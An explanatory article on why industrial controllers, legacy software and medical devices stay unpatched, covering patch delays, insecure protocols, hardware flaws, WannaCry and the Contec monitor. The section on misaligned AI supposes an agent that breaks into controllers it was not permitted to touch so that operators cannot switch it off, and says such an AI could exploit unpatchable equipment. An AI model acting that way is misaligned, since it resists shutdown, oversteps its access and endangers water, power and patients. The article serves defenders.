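# Unpatchable legacy systems as a persistent attack surface for misaligned AI

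## What makes a system unpatchable?

A system is unpatchable when its owner cannot in practice remove a security flaw, because no fix exists, the fix cannot be installed soon enough, or the flaw lies in the design or the hardware. The problem mostly affects computers that run physical equipment. Owners keep these computers for ten to fifteen years, sometimes much longer, compared with three to five for an office computer, and can seldom switch them off.

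### A pump controller as an example

Suppose a waterworks pumps water up into a storage tank, where a sensor measures the level. A small rugged computer beside the pump, called a programmable logic controller (PLC), starts the pump when the level is low and stops it when the tank is full. The controller's built-in operating software is its firmware. Computers that monitor or control physical equipment are called operational technology (OT), and the OT that runs a whole plant, grid or pipeline is an industrial control system (ICS). *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the US government's handbook on the subject, also counts building automation, transport systems and door-access systems as OT.

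Now suppose that any machine on the waterworks' network can change the level at which the pump stops, without a password. That is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is a working way to use the vulnerability, such as a small program that keeps the pump off. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability, in this case a new version of the firmware that asks for a password. The attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could try to enter or affect the system. Here, those points are the controller's network socket, the laptop that engineers plug into it, the maintenance firm's remote connection, and the cabinet door. A vulnerability can exist in a device for years before anyone writes an exploit, and an exploit has no effect on a controller that the attacker cannot reach.

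An office computer usually receives patches automatically, and the user only has to restart it. At a waterworks, someone has to learn that the flaw affects a pump's controller, obtain the new firmware, test it, choose an hour when the town can do without the pump, install the firmware, and check that the installation worked. The *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, from the US standards institute NIST, lists other ways to respond: accept the risk, put other protections around the device, pass some of the cost to an insurer, or stop using the device. Only a patch or an upgrade removes the vulnerability while preserving everything the system could do before.

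The same guide has a broad category for "unpatchable assets". It includes any system that the owner cannot easily patch within a reasonable time, including one that has to run without interruption for long periods. A controller that operators can stop only one day a year therefore counts, even though it does eventually get patched. The category covers several quite different situations, which have different remedies.

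### No fix exists

A product reaches its end of support when its maker stops issuing security fixes, and a vulnerability discovered after that normally remains. Stouffer and colleagues note that many operational technology (OT) systems run on old operating systems that their makers no longer support. Long equipment lifetimes explain much of this. Control equipment that a plant keeps for fifteen years will outlast several generations of the ordinary computer parts and software inside it. Lee (2026), in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, cites the WannaCry worm, a self-spreading program that hit Britain's National Health Service hard in 2017. Machines still running Windows XP, which was already past its end of support, contributed to the damage.

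A system is even harder to patch if its maker has gone out of business. The source code may be lost, along with the cryptographic keys that some devices require for new firmware. An outside programmer or an AI model might still write a patch, but someone would have to test it and get the device to accept it.

The remaining options are to replace the system, renew its support or protect it from outside. In May 2026, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advised replacing technology that is out of support or bringing it back within support, especially where outsiders can reach it, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. Support can be renewed only if the maker still exists and is willing to provide it. NIST's sample entry for "legacy OT assets" illustrates the position of owners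 who can do neither. It lists "None" for software to patch, network isolation and physical security for existing protections, and "High" for the impact of a compromise.

### A fix exists but stays off the device

In this case the maker has released new firmware, but the plant can't easily install it. Many industrial processes run continuously, so operators have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Before the outage, both they and the vendor have to test the patch thoroughly. Stouffer and colleagues point out that a patch may introduce a greater risk to production or safety than the vulnerability it removes, or make a control program lose some of its functions.

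Certification can also delay patches. Lee observes that the approval for medical or industrial equipment often covers only a fixed set of software, so any change can require new testing. NIST adds that some manufacturers make customers wait for that testing, and that an owner who patches without waiting may void the warranty and lose future support. Distance can also make a system hard to patch. *Legacy Systems, Real-World Impacts*, a SecurityWeek column by a research executive at the security company runZero, gives the example of a circuit board hundreds of miles away on an oil field.

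This is the most hopeful situation, because the exposure can end on a known date. The owner puts a compensating control around the device until the patch can be installed at the next planned outage. This control protects the device while the flaw remains. If two controllers run in parallel, engineers may be able to update one while the other carries the load.

NIST's patching guide also criticizes how owners think about outages. It argues that people see an outage from patching as self-inflicted and one from an attack as someone else's doing, even though they have far more control over the first. Postponing patches also makes later patching harder, since a new patch may depend on all the earlier ones that nobody installed. This argument seems right for many systems, and it suggests that some systems considered unpatchable go unpatched because of budget and habit. It is less persuasive for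 a device whose failure during an update could hurt someone.

### The flaw is in the design

Many industrial protocols, the rules machines use to exchange messages, have no step for checking who sent a message. A controller that uses one will carry out any correctly formed command from any machine on its network. This is a result of the design rather than a programming mistake. The designers assumed that only trusted machines would be on the network, which was reasonable when control systems were separate from other computers and used specialized hardware. Plants have since moved to ordinary network equipment and connected their control systems to company offices and remote staff, but the protocols still rely on that assumption.

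CISA (2022), the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, issued advisories after the security company Forescout reported 56 vulnerabilities caused by insecure design in multiple vendors' operational technology (OT) products. Some in the industry disliked the label. Ron Fabela, co-founder of the industrial security firm SynSaber, told SiliconANGLE (2022) that these were engineering choices never meant for a list of vulnerabilities: "that's not a bug, it's a feature". That is a fair account of their history, but such a feature can still let a stranger make the system do something its owner did not allow, such as stopping a pump.

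A patch to one device does not cure this, because the machines at both ends have to follow new rules. Such rules exist, and have since the early 2000s. The usual method is signing: the sender attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key could have computed, and the receiver checks the code before acting. Signing leaves the message readable, unlike encryption, so operators can still watch their own traffic. In February 2026 CISA published guidance on why so few plants use any of this, drawing on interviews with operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy and food. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises the answers:

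- Upgrading a component to communicate securely can cost as much as the component did in the first place, sometimes with licence fees on top.
- Some protective messages in electrical systems must arrive within three milliseconds, and operators doubted that older devices could sign and check them in time.
- Signing schemes rely on digital certificates that expire, and operators feared that a lapsed certificate could cause a critical safety message to be dropped.
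- Many operators thought secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would have made faults harder to trace.

Only the last of these is a misunderstanding that better information could clear up. The cheaper remedy is to "wrap" the old protocol by placing a gateway in front of a group of devices to sign and check traffic between parts of the network. Messages behind the gateway remain unprotected, so an intruder who gets that far can still exploit the original flaw. WaterISAC, the water industry's security centre, expects this to continue for decades because the devices last so long (*CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators*, 2026).

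### The flaw is in the hardware

Firmware is replaceable, but the chips it runs on usually are not. In January 2023 Siemens disclosed a hardware vulnerability in its S7-1500 series controllers. A well-protected computer checks at start-up that its firmware is genuine. Each stage checks the next, starting with something that nobody can alter, called a root of trust. The affected controllers lacked a sound root of trust in their hardware, so an attacker could get altered firmware past the check. Yuanzhe Wu and Ang Cui of Red Balloon Security, who found the flaw, concluded that no firmware update could fix it because nobody can modify the hardware after it is made. Red Balloon Security's *Critical Architectural Vulnerabilities in Siemens SIMATIC S7-1500 Series* reports more than 100 affected products.

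Siemens planned no fix for the controllers already in use and redesigned the hardware instead. By January 2025 its advisory listed 38 new versions with a different start-up mechanism, and more were on the way. The full remedy is therefore to buy a new controller. SecurityWeek's columnist warns that it is uncertain whether replacements of this sort will work with the rest of the plant.

Siemens recommends that everyone else keep the controller in a locked cabinet, which is sound advice here because an attacker needs physical access to it. That requirement is largely why the flaw scores only 4.6 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. A permanent flaw like this one can be less dangerous than a patchable flaw whose patch hasn't been installed.

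### Old is not the same as unpatchable

Siemens was still selling the S7-1500 series and releasing new versions of it when the flaw came to light, so those controllers were unpatchable without being old. A legacy system, meaning one still in use after its design, parts or support have gone out of date, can run on a platform that its owner can still patch. Some banks, for example, run programs from the 1970s on IBM mainframes, which IBM continues to support with security fixes.

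Older systems are more likely to be unpatchable. Vendors end support or go out of business, and equipment designed when security was less of a concern stays in use. But listing a plant's oldest equipment is not a reliable way to identify what can't be patched.

### Misaligned AI and people who misuse AI

A misaligned AI pursues ends its developers and users did not intend. In human misuse, by contrast, the harmful aim comes from a person. A criminal might tell an AI agent, a model that takes actions with software tools over many steps, to break into a waterworks and hold the pumps to ransom. This is misuse, and the agent may be doing exactly what its user wants. But if the waterworks itself uses an agent to reduce its electricity bill, and the agent breaks into controllers it has no permission to touch to keep its operators from switching it off, the agent is misaligned, because nobody asked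 for or wanted the break-in.

Some cases fall between misuse and misalignment, such as an attacker's agent that goes on to attack targets the attacker never chose. An agent that misreads a gauge and stops the wrong pump has made a mistake, which is a different problem. The controller has the same vulnerability in all of these cases, and the same patch would remove it, if one existed.

Most of the public warnings so far are about people. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* quotes Whitehouse on the use of AI tools "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". Lee, who writes for the security arm of Cisco, which sells the firewalls Lee's article recommends, also has human attackers in mind. But what they describe would help any capable attacker. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of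 serious vulnerabilities on its own, some in decades-old code. According to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, Anthropic gave the model to twelve launch partners and more than forty other organisations, for defensive work only. Lee points out that even a custom-built device almost certainly contains common software libraries. When one of those libraries is repaired, attackers can learn from the published patch what is wrong with the copy in an old controller.

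Defensive AI, which finds, fixes or blocks weaknesses on an owner's behalf, may repair much of the world's modern software but leave these older and harder cases unchanged. Attackers would have fewer ways into new systems but would keep their existing ways into equipment that moves water, electricity and medicine. A misaligned AI with enough skill could use these too, and no software update would close them.

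## Why do industrial control systems go unpatched for so long?

Industrial control systems go unpatched mainly because the plants that use them seldom stop. A patch usually has to pass several rounds of testing and approval, then wait for a planned shutdown. If a plant stops once a year, the wait for the shutdown alone averages six months. Many control systems also use protocols that never verify who sent a command, and prompt patching does little to fix this weakness.

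### The parts of a control system

Suppose a chemical plant heats a liquid in a tank with steam. A sensor measures the temperature and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC). The controller compares it with a target, called the set point, adjusts the steam valve slightly, and reads the sensor again. Stouffer and colleagues write that each cycle of such a loop can take from milliseconds to minutes, and that people may be unable to do the same job reliably by hand.

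Staff use two other computers to work with the controller. The operator screen shows the temperature and any alarms, and lets operators change the set point. Engineers use the engineering workstation to write the controller's program and load it onto the controller. Anyone who takes over the workstation can therefore change how the controller behaves as well as its set point. Both machines are often ordinary Windows computers.

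A plant like this usually also has a separate safety controller, with its own sensor and its own way of shutting off the steam. If the temperature passes a fixed limit, the safety controller cuts the steam whatever the main controller is doing. Traditionally the two were not connected, so a fault in one could not affect the other. Some newer products combine them, which lets operators see the state of the safety system but reduces that separation.

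Patching some of these parts is more disruptive than patching others. Restarting an operator screen may leave staff unable to see the tank for a few minutes, unless they have a second screen. While the main controller restarts, nothing regulates the steam valve unless the plant has a spare controller running in parallel.

### Why reliability came before authentication

If a controller wrongly refuses a command to close the steam valve, the tank may overheat, whereas an office computer that wrongly refuses a login only wastes a few minutes. Designers therefore wanted every command to take effect at once, and a password was one more thing that could go wrong. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) is a guide to running plants on the assumption that no machine is trustworthy just because it is on the network, yet it still calls emergency access "non-negotiable"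 and tells plants to prepare override accounts so that safety never depends on a login.

Older devices may also lack password protection, encryption and error logging, and may not have the computing power to support adding them later, according to Stouffer and colleagues.

While plants were isolated, there was little to defend against. As WeLiveSecurity's *Cybersecurity for the long haul* points out, it made sense then to leave a working production line alone, since any change might break it. Operators kept this habit even after their plants were no longer isolated.

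### What delays a patch

Suppose the maker of the tank's controller publishes new firmware that removes a serious vulnerability. Before the plant can install it, staff need to know that they have that controller. Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025) report in *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* that most organisations struggle to keep a complete inventory of their operational technology (OT). In an office, a scanning program would query every machine on the network and list those that responded. CISA warns that ordinary scanning can knock an old industrial device offline, so plants mostly monitor existing traffic instead, which can miss devices on isolated parts of the network. The problem is common enough that CISA and agencies from five other countries have issued joint guidance specifically on creating an OT inventory.

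Matching a plant's inventory to new warnings is often manual work. Huff and colleagues examined almost 1,400 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and found that 73.9% of the makers' advisories were web pages for people to read. Only 12.4% used the standard format that a computer could compare with an inventory. Older products also rarely come with a list of their software components, so a flaw in a shared component can affect a controller without anyone at the plant knowing.

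The next step is vendor approval. A plant that patches without it may lose the vendor's support, and Stouffer and colleagues note that sometimes no other company offers any. The Windows machines need approval too, so after Microsoft releases a patch, the plant waits until the control vendor has confirmed that its own software still runs. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) adds that installing security software on a vendor's system, which is one substitute for patching, can also void the support agreement.

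If the operator screen runs a version of Windows that is past its end of support, there is normally no patch to approve. Upgrading Windows may then require a new version of the control software, which the plant has to buy and test. In the catalogue that Huff and colleagues studied, operating systems accounted for 25.2% of the entries, while only two entries were specifically industrial control software. They estimate that about two thirds of the entries could plausibly be present in OT. A plant therefore has to watch for news about ordinary software like Windows as well as about controllers. These figures don't show that controllers are safer than Windows, because the catalogue covers attacks on everyone, including offices.

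A board then reviews the change. In CISA's description, engineers check that it will work, safety staff look for effects on the protective systems, and operations staff decide whether production can tolerate the outage. For older equipment, someone also checks that the change fits within space and power limits. Managers sign off, and the plant makes a full backup immediately before and after the change. Ideally, engineers test the patch on a duplicate system first. If a duplicate costs too much, CISA says the plant should at least ask the vendor how it tested the patch.

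A patch may also require revalidation, in which the plant shows again that the system does what it was approved to do. For the safety controller, that means showing that it still cuts off the steam at the right temperature. If one product handles both control and safety, a patch to the control functions may require revalidating the safety functions too.

Some of this caution is justified. *To Patch or Not to Patch* cites the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released in 2024, which crashed computers at hospitals, airlines and banks and cost an estimated $5.4 billion in the United States alone. After a year of dealing with OT makers, the security company Forescout concluded in 2023 that these makers often release incomplete patches, which fix one instance of a mistake but not its cause. A plant that installs one of these at its annual shutdown may have to wait a year to install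 the corrected version.

### How long a patch waits

Suppose a plant installs patches only during its yearly shutdown, and the vendor releases a patch at a random time. The wait is equally likely to be any length from zero to twelve months, so it averages six months. In general, if shutdowns come every *T* months, the average wait is *T*/2 months.

Testing and approval add to this. If they take *d* months, the patch has to wait for the first shutdown at least *d* months after its release, and the average rises to *d* + *T*/2. The plant may also leave the patch out of a shutdown because other work has filled the schedule. If that happens with probability *q* each time, the patch misses *q*/(1 − *q*) shutdowns on average, and each miss costs another *T* months:

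average wait = *d* + *T*/2 + *T* × *q*/(1 − *q*)

Some illustrative cases:

| Shutdowns | Testing and approval | Chance of missing a shutdown | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | None | None | 6 months | 12 months |
| Every year | 3 months | None | 9 months | 15 months |
| Every year | 3 months | 1 in 4 | 13 months | No limit |
| Every 4 years | 3 months | None | 27 months | 51 months |

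Irregular shutdowns lengthen the average wait to install a patch. If the gaps between shutdowns alternate between six and eighteen months, the plant still stops once a year on average, but a patch is three times as likely to be released during a long gap as during a short one. Excluding time for testing, the average wait is then seven and a half months, compared with six months if shutdowns are exactly a year apart.

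By the same arithmetic, a plant that receives ten relevant patches a year and takes nine months to install each one has, on average, seven or eight open vulnerabilities at any time for which a fix already exists. Real plants vary a great deal. Huff and colleagues cite measurement studies that found patching slow and uneven, for much the same reasons as above.

AI can shorten the time a maker needs to write a patch, and possibly some of the testing, but it doesn't make the plant stop more often. In the second row of the table, testing accounts for three of the nine months, so the average wait would still be six months even if AI removed all of the testing.

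Forescout describes a vulnerability that someone reported in July 2015 without giving details. A public presentation revealed the details in May 2016, and in December 2016 attackers used the flaw as part of Industroyer, malware that targeted Ukraine's power grid. A plant with yearly shutdowns and three months of testing would have had time to patch in the seventeen months after the first report, provided it missed no shutdown. But an owner who began only when the details came out had seven months, less than the nine that such a plant waits on average. Forescout advises choosing what to patch by how much harm a failure would do, because the likelihood of an attack can change faster than a plant can react.

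Owners can shorten the wait by patching equipment while it runs. *ICSPatch* (2022) describes a research prototype that inserts a small correction into a controller's program during the idle moments between its cycles. The prototype patched a controller connected to a simulated desalination plant without interrupting the process. CISA now recommends such "hot patching" where possible. But the prototype corrects the control program rather than the maker's firmware, and a real plant's operators would still want to test and approve the change. For some flaws, hot patching could remove the *T*/2 term from the formula, but not the *d* term.

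### Insecure by design

Some control systems stay unpatched because there is no patch to install at the next shutdown. If a protocol lacks authentication, a fix may not exist until the maker designs a replacement. In the early 2010s, the security firm Digital Bond studied such equipment in Project Basecamp and coined the phrase "insecure by design" to describe it.

Ten years later, in June 2022, Forescout published OT:ICEFALL to see how much had changed. Its researchers analysed products from ten makers, among them Emerson, Honeywell, Motorola, Omron, Siemens and Yokogawa. The products included PLCs, building controllers, engineering workstations and a safety controller. Forescout sorted the study's 56 vulnerabilities into four groups:

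- protocols for programming equipment that were insecure;
- weak encryption or faulty login checks;
- firmware updates that the device did not properly verify;
- normal functions of the device that let an outsider run their own code on it.

Forescout's main finding was that such flaws were still widespread. 74% of the affected product families had some form of security certification, which gave buyers reason to trust them. Forescout attributes this partly to evaluations that covered only a few parts of a product, or that tested only whether a security function was present and worked in normal use. A login screen passes the second kind of test even if an attacker can bypass it.

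None of the systems that Forescout checked for signed control programs supported them, so a controller could not confirm that a new program came from the plant's own engineers. It had to rely on the connection's security, and nine of the 56 flaws were unauthenticated protocols.

Many makers had kept their protocols secret, but the study suggests this offered little protection. Forescout's researchers needed between one day and two person-weeks to work out a single proprietary protocol, and five to six person-months for a complex system with several protocols.

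Owners could also easily miss design flaws. They track what they need to fix using the numbers assigned in the public list of vulnerabilities, but insecure designs had not always received numbers. An owner could have an efficient patching process and never learn that the plant's controllers accepted commands from anyone. This seems a good reason to list such flaws as vulnerabilities, even if the makers built them in on purpose.

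OT:ICEFALL is more than four years old. Its percentages describe only the products Forescout examined, which were not a random sample of the market. Forescout also sells the network monitoring it recommends as a remedy. But advisories from CISA and the vendors confirm the individual flaws. Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL* page gives a final count, from 2023, of 61 vulnerabilities in more than 100 device models from 13 makers.

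### What makers have changed

Some makers have replaced the weak designs. Wetzels and Hassanien (2023), in *Concluding OT:ICEFALL*, describe power meters from Schneider Electric that sent usernames and passwords in readable form with every message, over a protocol designed about thirty years earlier. Schneider added an encrypted version of the protocol and stopped sending the password each time. Forescout praised this as a significant achievement for such an old protocol, but the encrypted version was off by default, so each owner has to turn it on.

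Before version 3.17 of WinCC OA, Siemens's software for supervising large sites, the user's own computer checked the password, and the server could not reliably verify that the check had taken place. Newer versions check the password on the server by default, but Wetzels and Hassanien found that customers still choose the old method because it works better with single sign-on, where staff use one login for everything.

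In May 2021, before OT:ICEFALL came out, Siemens introduced encrypted connections between its S7-1200 and S7-1500 controllers and their engineering software and operator screens (Siemens, 2021). Each controller now has a digital certificate to prove its identity. The controllers also refuse all older kinds of connection by default, which makes this a stronger change than Schneider's because owners get the protection without doing anything.

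Age explains only some of the remaining flaws. Forescout found that some persisted in older product lines because new versions had to work with existing equipment. It also found similar mistakes in newer designs, which it attributed to makers not understanding basic security design. Makers have improved their products faster than plants have adopted the improvements. CISA wrote in April 2026 that most OT networks still operate without authentication or encryption.

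### Why a new controller may run in an old mode

Suppose the chemical plant replaces the controller on its steam-heated tank with a new model that supports authentication. The operator screen is ten years old, comes from another company, and supports only the old protocol. If the new controller requires authentication, the screen goes blank and the operators can't see the temperature. The plant could replace the screen too, but it also displays data from forty other controllers, and a new screen would have to work with all of them. The engineer who has to restart production by Monday will probably set the new controller to accept the old protocol without authentication.

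Manufacturers expect plants to upgrade gradually. In 2021, Siemens offered a compatibility mode that lets a controller accept both the old and new kinds of connection. Plants can then move their machines over one by one, which is probably the only way many of them could upgrade at all. Until they finish, though, an intruder on the network can still use the old kind of connection, so the controller is little better protected than before.

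COPA-DATA's *Is zenon affected by the vulnerabilities in Siemens S7 PLCs?* shows how incompatible software can undo a patch. COPA-DATA makes zenon, operator software that works with controllers from many companies. After researchers found serious vulnerabilities in a range of Siemens controllers, Siemens told owners to update the firmware, move the control program to the 2021 engineering software, and load it again. Full protection also required a setting that refuses older connections. That setting stopped zenon from communicating with the controller through its usual Siemens drivers, so customers had to turn it off. A plant in this position could test and approve the patch, shut down to install it, record it as installed, and remain partly exposed. Siemens still advises owners to keep their controllers updated and away from poorly protected networks, and it repeated this after a US warning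 about its S7 series in August 2026.

CISA says that owners often disable secure versions of industrial protocols for this reason, or because the equipment is easier to connect without them. It recommends phasing out insecure equipment gradually through new purchases. Even so, a plant that replaces its equipment piece by piece over fifteen years may need the insecure version of a protocol for most of that time, because it must keep that version available until the last device that depends on it is gone.

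## Why do hospitals keep medical devices that cannot be updated?

Hospitals keep these devices mainly because they still serve their medical purpose, and removing one would delay or weaken a patient's care. Usually only the manufacturer can change a device's software, and manufacturers often end support while the device has years of useful life left. Many people also wrongly believe that US regulators forbid security patches.

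### How a scanner comes to run old software

Suppose a hospital bought an MRI scanner in 2012. Its computer runs Windows 7, because buying an operating system is cheaper for the manufacturer than writing one. Microsoft's standard support ended in January 2020, when the scanner was eight years old and its images were as good as ever. In *Aging Technology, Emerging Threats*, Jump (2025) told the US Congress that commercial software and chips help manufacturers keep costs down, but that devices often depend on these components well past the lifetime the components' developers intended. Jump runs MedSec, a security consultancy that works for many medical device manufacturers.

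Like a plant's operator screens, a medical device may not work with a newer version of Windows until its maker updates the device's own software. GAO's *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023), a report from the US Congress's audit office, lists reliance on the maker's update process as a possible cause of late patching. The maker may decide that updating a model it no longer sells isn't worth the work.

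When support for the scanner itself ends, responsibility for its security passes to the hospital. Jump calls this "risk transfer" and notes that no current US regulation prohibits the hospital from continuing to use the device. The hospital still can't change the software, though a large one may have security staff who can put other protections around the scanner. Jump points out that small and rural hospitals may lack both the staff and a proper inventory of their devices.

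Infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate, are cheaper than scanners, but a hospital may own hundreds of them, with many in use at any moment. Patient monitors are hard to disconnect because they send their readings to a central nursing station, which lets fewer staff watch more patients. A hospital that takes its monitors off the network may need extra nurses at the bedside.

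Joseph Saunders, head of the security company RunSafe, writes in Healthcare Innovation's *Healthcare Raises the Bar on Medical Device Security, But Vulnerabilities Remain* that support for a device may end before there is any clinical need to replace it. Keeping an unsupported scanner is often reasonable, because withdrawing a hospital's only scanner is certain to delay every patient waiting for it, while an attack might never come. Keeping it is harder to justify if the maker announced the end of support years ahead and the hospital never budgeted for a new one.

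### What US regulators allow

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, states in a fact sheet on myths about updating them that manufacturers "can always update a medical device for cybersecurity". It typically doesn't need to review changes made only to strengthen security. This policy dates from 2012 or earlier, since an FDA notice archived that year makes the same point. An Indiana University security page also lists as a myth the belief that patching a regulated medical system requires onerous paperwork and FDA approval.

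The FDA accepts that hospitals may need to patch devices themselves, but it recommends that they work closely with the manufacturer because any change requires a risk assessment.

The FDA requires manufacturers to validate their patches. For an infusion pump, the maker would have to show that the patched pump still delivers the right dose at the right rate and sounds its alarms. The main obstacle is therefore the maker's own testing, which costs money and may bring in little for a discontinued product. In practice, devices cannot always be patched, since permission to patch does not help if the maker has gone out of business.

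Regulation can still discourage some updates. The security law that took effect in March 2023 doesn't apply to devices introduced before then unless the maker changes them enough to need a new FDA submission. According to Jump, a device that needs one has to meet current security requirements, even if the change had nothing to do with security. A maker might therefore prefer to leave a fifteen-year-old design alone. A patch that only fixes a vulnerability normally wouldn't trigger these requirements.

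### How many devices have known flaws

There seems to be no public count of medical devices that can't be updated. Most available figures cover known vulnerabilities, including those with patches, and many come from companies that sell protection for hospital networks.

Claroty (2025), one of these companies, has the largest recent sample, covering more than 2.25 million connected medical devices in 351 healthcare organisations. It looked for vulnerabilities that attackers had already exploited somewhere, and found them in 28% of imaging devices, such as X-ray machines and MRI scanners. Claroty also reports that 99% of the organisations had at least one affected device, but this figure would be high even if affected devices were rare. The organisations average about 6,400 medical devices each, so if only one device in a thousand were affected, a typical organisation would still have six.

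RunSafe, which sells security products, surveyed 551 healthcare professionals in the United States, Britain and Germany for its 2026 index, according to 24x7 Magazine. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of Healthcare Organizations Report Medical Device Cyber-Attacks* reports that 28% of organisations said they used devices past their end of support, and 44% said they used devices with known, unpatched vulnerabilities. Both shares are probably too low, since people can only report the devices they know about.

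Another common figure is that 53% of connected devices in hospitals have known critical vulnerabilities. GAO takes it from a 2022 FBI notice, which gave the figure as of January 2022 and counted other connected equipment as well as medical devices. *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices* (Hodson, 2026) still presents 53% as the current share of hospital equipment, but the figure is almost five years old if it has the same origin.

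Hodson's article about a research project at the scanner maker Siemens Healthineers also reports that critical security updates to hospital equipment take an average of 491 days to apply. That is nearly twice the nine-month average for the chemical plant with yearly shutdowns. Hodson attributes the delay partly to understaffed security teams and partly to clinical staff who fear that an update will disrupt their work.

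Changes in encryption will probably make more devices obsolete. *Critical Medical Devices Unable to Support PQC Transition* (Coker, 2026) reports that just 6% of connected medical devices can support post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The figure comes from Forescout, another security vendor.

### WannaCry, 2017

The WannaCry worm began to spread on the morning of 12 May 2017 through a vulnerability in Windows file sharing. It encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom in Bitcoin. Its makers had not specifically targeted the National Health Service (NHS). That evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in the program, which stopped it from locking more machines.

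The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that most of the NHS devices infected in the WannaCry attack ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported at the time and had already patched. A minority ran the obsolete Windows XP. *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018), by the health service's chief information officer, concluded that this was "not an attack on unsupported software". Neither review gives the number of infected machines in each group. On the day of the attack, about 5% of all NHS computers and medical equipment ran XP, while more than 90% of devices ran Windows 7.

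Microsoft had released the patch on 14 March, 59 days earlier. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, sent alerts in March and April but had no power to enforce them. Smart found that none of the 80 affected hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals, had applied the patch as advised. Better firewall settings would have protected them even without the patch.

Medical equipment was harder to protect because some MRI scanners and blood analysers had Windows XP built in, and hospitals generally depended on the vendors to update them. NHS officials told the National Audit Office that the vendors' support was often poor. WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the total, and hospitals disconnected others as a precaution. Even when a scanner still worked, doctors might be unable to open its images on an infected or disconnected computer.

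Microsoft issued a patch for XP immediately after the attack, so the earlier lack of one was due to its support policy, not a technical limit. Hospitals could also replace much of their XP equipment once they made it a priority. Smart reports that XP's share of NHS devices fell from 18% to 1.8% in the eighteen months to January 2018.

The attack infected 34 of England's 236 trusts and disrupted another 46. Five hospitals had to divert emergency patients. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the total, including follow-ups, was about 19,500. At least 139 patients with an urgent referral for possible cancer had their appointments cancelled. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients, though the effects of a delayed cancer diagnosis might not appear for months.

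*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen et al., 2019) compared hospital records from infected and uninfected trusts. Infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients during the week of the attack and cancelled about 13,500 more outpatient appointments than expected. The paper valued the lost hospital activity at £5.9 million. The government's estimate, which included the cost of restoring computers and data, was about £92 million.

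### The Contec patient monitor, 2025

On 30 January 2025, CISA and the FDA warned hospitals about the Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor that displays vital signs. It had been on the market since about 2005, according to Englert. CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* reports that all three firmware versions analysts examined could leak patient data and had a backdoor, a hidden function that could let outsiders bypass the monitor's security. An attacker could exploit every vulnerable monitor on a shared network at once, according to CISA's *ICS Medical Advisory* (2025).

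No patch was available at first. The FDA's instructions, in FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025), depended on how a hospital used the monitor:

- If staff relied on watching it remotely, they should unplug it and find an alternative.
- If they didn't, they should disconnect the network cable, turn off any wireless connection, and use the monitor only at the bedside.
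- If they couldn't turn off the wireless connection, they should stop using the monitor.

The FDA also told staff to watch for readings that didn't match the patient's condition, and referred them to CISA's list of protective measures. It had authorised the monitor only for wired connections, but some units on the market had wireless connections.

In July 2025 the FDA announced that Contec had produced a patch, which hospitals had to request from the company. The patch removes the monitor's networking completely, so it has much the same effect as unplugging the cable. Hospitals that used the monitors only at the bedside lose nothing by installing it, but those that watched them from a nursing station still have to buy new monitors or assign more nurses.

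An adviser to the American Hospital Association guessed that "thousands" of the vulnerable Contec patient monitors existed, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Cybersecurity Weakness Discovered in Certain Contec Patient Monitors*. The FDA knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths linked to the vulnerabilities.

### Manipulated devices and delayed care

An attacker could hurt patients by changing what a device does or by disabling systems and delaying care. There is good evidence that delayed care after cyberattacks has contributed to deaths, but there appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker injuring a patient by manipulating a device.

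The FBI warned, in the notice that GAO cites, that attackers could make devices give false readings or overdoses. Similar errors have already hurt people without any attacker. Programming errors in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine sometimes gave patients hundreds of times the normal dose, according to the trade magazine Control. By November 2025, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries associated with glucose sensors that gave falsely low readings.

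But attackers seldom seem to need the devices to break in. According to Jump, ransomware rarely starts in a medical device and more often gets in through a person, such as an employee who clicks on a malicious link. It can then spread to devices that the hospital has not separated from the rest of its network. Digital Health Insights (2026) counted seven medical technology companies that disclosed cyberattacks in the first half of 2026, and none of the attacks involved a compromised device. In RunSafe's survey, 24% of organisations reported that an attack or exploited vulnerability had affected their medical devices, but this doesn't mean anyone had altered a dose or a reading. Some manipulation could go unnoticed, though, because a hospital might mistake it for an ordinary fault.

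The clearest case of harm from delayed care is the June 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust found that a long wait for a blood test result contributed to a patient's death. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) describes this as the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed such a link. The Independent reports that the attack harmed 170 patients and led two trusts to cancel more than 10,000 appointments.

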